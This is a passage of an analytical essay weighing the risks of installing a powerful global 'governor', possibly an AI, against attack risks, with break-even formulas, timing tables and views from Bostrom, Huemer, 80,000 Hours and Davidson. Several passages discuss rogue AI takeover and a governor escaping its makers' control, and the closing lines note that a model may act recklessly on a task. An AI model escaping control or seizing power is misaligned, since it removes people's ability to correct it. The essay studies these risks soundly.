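Advocates can reasonably reply that a hostile power might take over the world anyway. 80,000 Hours estimated the chance of permanent rule at about 0.3 percent over the next century by multiplying a 25 percent chance that technology makes it possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody attempts it and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Others think a takeover by a rogue AI is much more likely. If its chance is 10 percent and a good governor would prevent it, the tolerable chance in the second case rises from 0.9 percent to about 11 percent. Most of the danger removed would then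 come from AI, so the argument about lone attackers would hardly matter.

### The value of waiting

The test compares installing a governor now with never installing one, which leaves out the option of installing one later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) studies the same choice for superintelligence in general. It cites a rule from an earlier model by Binder, which is to wait as long as the chance of success is growing proportionally faster than the background danger accumulates.

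Suppose the chance of a hostile governor is 30 percent today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Count a good governor as perfectly safe and a hostile one as no better than devastation. The rule then gives these waits:

| Case | Best time to wait | Chance of reaching safety if installed now | Chance after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is one in ten million | 7 years | 70% | 76% |
| The same, with weaker remedies | 27 years | 70% | 94% |
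| P is one in a billion | 49 years | 70% | 99% |

Even in the most dangerous case, where a 30 percent risk easily passes the break-even test, it would be better to wait seven years. But if research were so slow that it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, it would be better in that case to install the governor at once. Bostrom likewise found that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while intermediate progress favours the longest waits.

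He usually arrives at delays of less than ten years, partly because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might save many of them. He also counts only people alive now, and notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes their existence safer. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

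Waiting also lets people learn how large the danger is. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion, and the governor has a 20 percent chance of being hostile. Without a governor, the average risk of devastation is 30 percent. Installing one immediately would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent. If people could first find out which value was right and install the governor only if it was the higher one, the chance would fall to about 11 percent. They could learn from failed plots and from laboratory trials with beginners, though they might learn too late, from a successful attack.

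For the same reason, Bostrom prefers a policy that responds to test results over a launch date fixed in advance. He adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. They lose that ability once a governor that nobody can remove is in place.

He expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have a finished system to study, so he often recommends building quickly and then pausing before deployment. This advice is harder to follow with a governor, because a finished governor that has not yet taken power would be an obvious target for theft or attack.

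### Benefits and burdens of a good governor

A good governor might do much more than stop attackers. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that global institutions able to settle disputes would reduce most of the extinction risks that researchers discuss. Rivalry between great powers makes them careless. For example, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Better cooperation would also help with climate change and pandemics, and states could spend less on their armed forces, which cost $2.4 trillion in 2023.

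Bostrom's 2019 paper lists further benefits of surveillance and global governance, including milder punishments, more trade and perhaps more help for the world's poor.

To include such benefits, let b be their value as a share of the harm of devastation. The condition becomes:

h < (r0 − r1 + b) / (c − r1 + b)

If b is 0.1, the tolerable chance in the second case rises from 0.9 percent to about 10 percent. Nearly all of that increase comes from the promise of a better world, so anyone who relies on the higher figure is no longer arguing mainly from the risk of mass destruction.

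Only benefits that people could not get without a governor belong in b. A superintelligence could look for cures without commanding any police, for example. The system that Jebari and Adler describe could be a voluntary union of states. They also discuss a proposal by Daniel Deudney, who thinks a single world state is not the best protection against nuclear weapons. He would require several separate authorities to agree before the weapons could be released. This would provide much of the benefit of peace between states without a single ruler, but it would do little to stop someone from making a pathogen at home.

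Constant surveillance and the loss of self-government are burdens even under a good governor, and they make b smaller or negative. If living under its rule for 50 years were a hundredth as bad as devastation, then in the second case nobody should install the governor, even if they were certain it was benevolent. In the first case, the same burden would barely change the answer.

### Rights and very large stakes

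Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think jailing an innocent person is wrong whatever it prevents, so a lower r1 can't justify it. The calculation also adds everyone's risks together, although a hostile governor would probably treat dissidents and minorities worst, and they may never have agreed to take the risk.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, a libertarian, finds this position hard to maintain. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he supposes that humanity could last another million years with eight billion people alive at a time, or 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He expects that technology will eventually let any individual destroy the species. He suggests that everyone, including government officials, may have to live under constant monitoring, and asks readers for a better alternative.

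One reader replied that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but answered that this does not solve the problem of dangerous individuals.

The reader's point is stronger than that answer suggests, because the 100 trillion lives count on both sides. A one-in-a-million chance that a governor ruins the whole future is also an expected loss of 100 million lives. The size of the future is a reason to take great care with both risks, but to choose between them we have to compare their probabilities.

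Most people who believe in rights don't think rights are absolute. But before overriding one, they could demand strong evidence that the danger is real and that nothing milder would work. An uncertain estimate of P would not meet that demand, even if the average result favoured a governor.

### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

Everything in the test scales with c, and people disagree deeply about the value of c. 80,000 Hours holds that permanent totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, since billions of people might suffer with little hope of escape. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose classification 80,000 Hours adopts, counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives it.

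Huemer, by contrast, leans toward treating extinction as the worse danger, because it prevents all future lives, while people under an intrusive state can go on living and having children. But he expressly excludes concentration camps and bans on criticizing the government from the state he considers, so he compares extinction with a much milder regime than the one 80,000 Hours fears.

Part of the disagreement is about whether life under the tyranny would be worth living. Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and call the value of a future under the hostile governor v. If devastation means extinction, then:

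c = (1 − v) / (1 − 0) = 1 − v

If most lives under the governor are still worth living, v is above zero and c is below 1. The democracy institute V-Dem counts about half of today's countries as autocracies, but few people would say extinction would be better for everyone in them. For c to reach 10, v would have to be −9, meaning the tyranny was nine times as bad as a good future is good. Ordinary oppression would not be that bad, though a ruler that tortured vast numbers of people or conscious machines might be.

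The comparison changes if humanity could recover from the devastation. Bostrom's definition includes a disaster that kills 15 percent of the world's population, after which the survivors might rebuild. Suppose such a disaster destroys 5 percent of the future's value, while a hostile governor permanently destroys half of it. Then c is 10, even if the governor tortures no one. The last column of the first table, which is extreme if an attack would kill everyone, is therefore reasonable if some people would survive.

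How long the tyranny lasts matters just as much. If humanity has a million-year future, as Huemer assumes, a tyranny that collapsed after a thousand years would take up only 0.1 percent of it, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. But if an AI ruler could last for millions of years, as Forethought argues, humanity would have little hope of outliving it.

A longer horizon also makes a good governor more valuable. With P at one in a billion, the tolerable chance of a hostile governor rises from 0.9 percent over 50 years to 16 percent over 1,000. But the governor would have to stay good for all that time, so the chance that it turns hostile may also grow.

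Finally, c depends on who is hostile. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he calls rough, that future AI systems may plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are more patient and honest than people are. If so, a governor that escaped its makers' control could be less terrible than one that faithfully obeyed a dictator. This is a reason to worry about the makers too, but it is only weak reassurance about the machine, because a model can be pleasant in conversation and still act recklessly when it has a task to finish.
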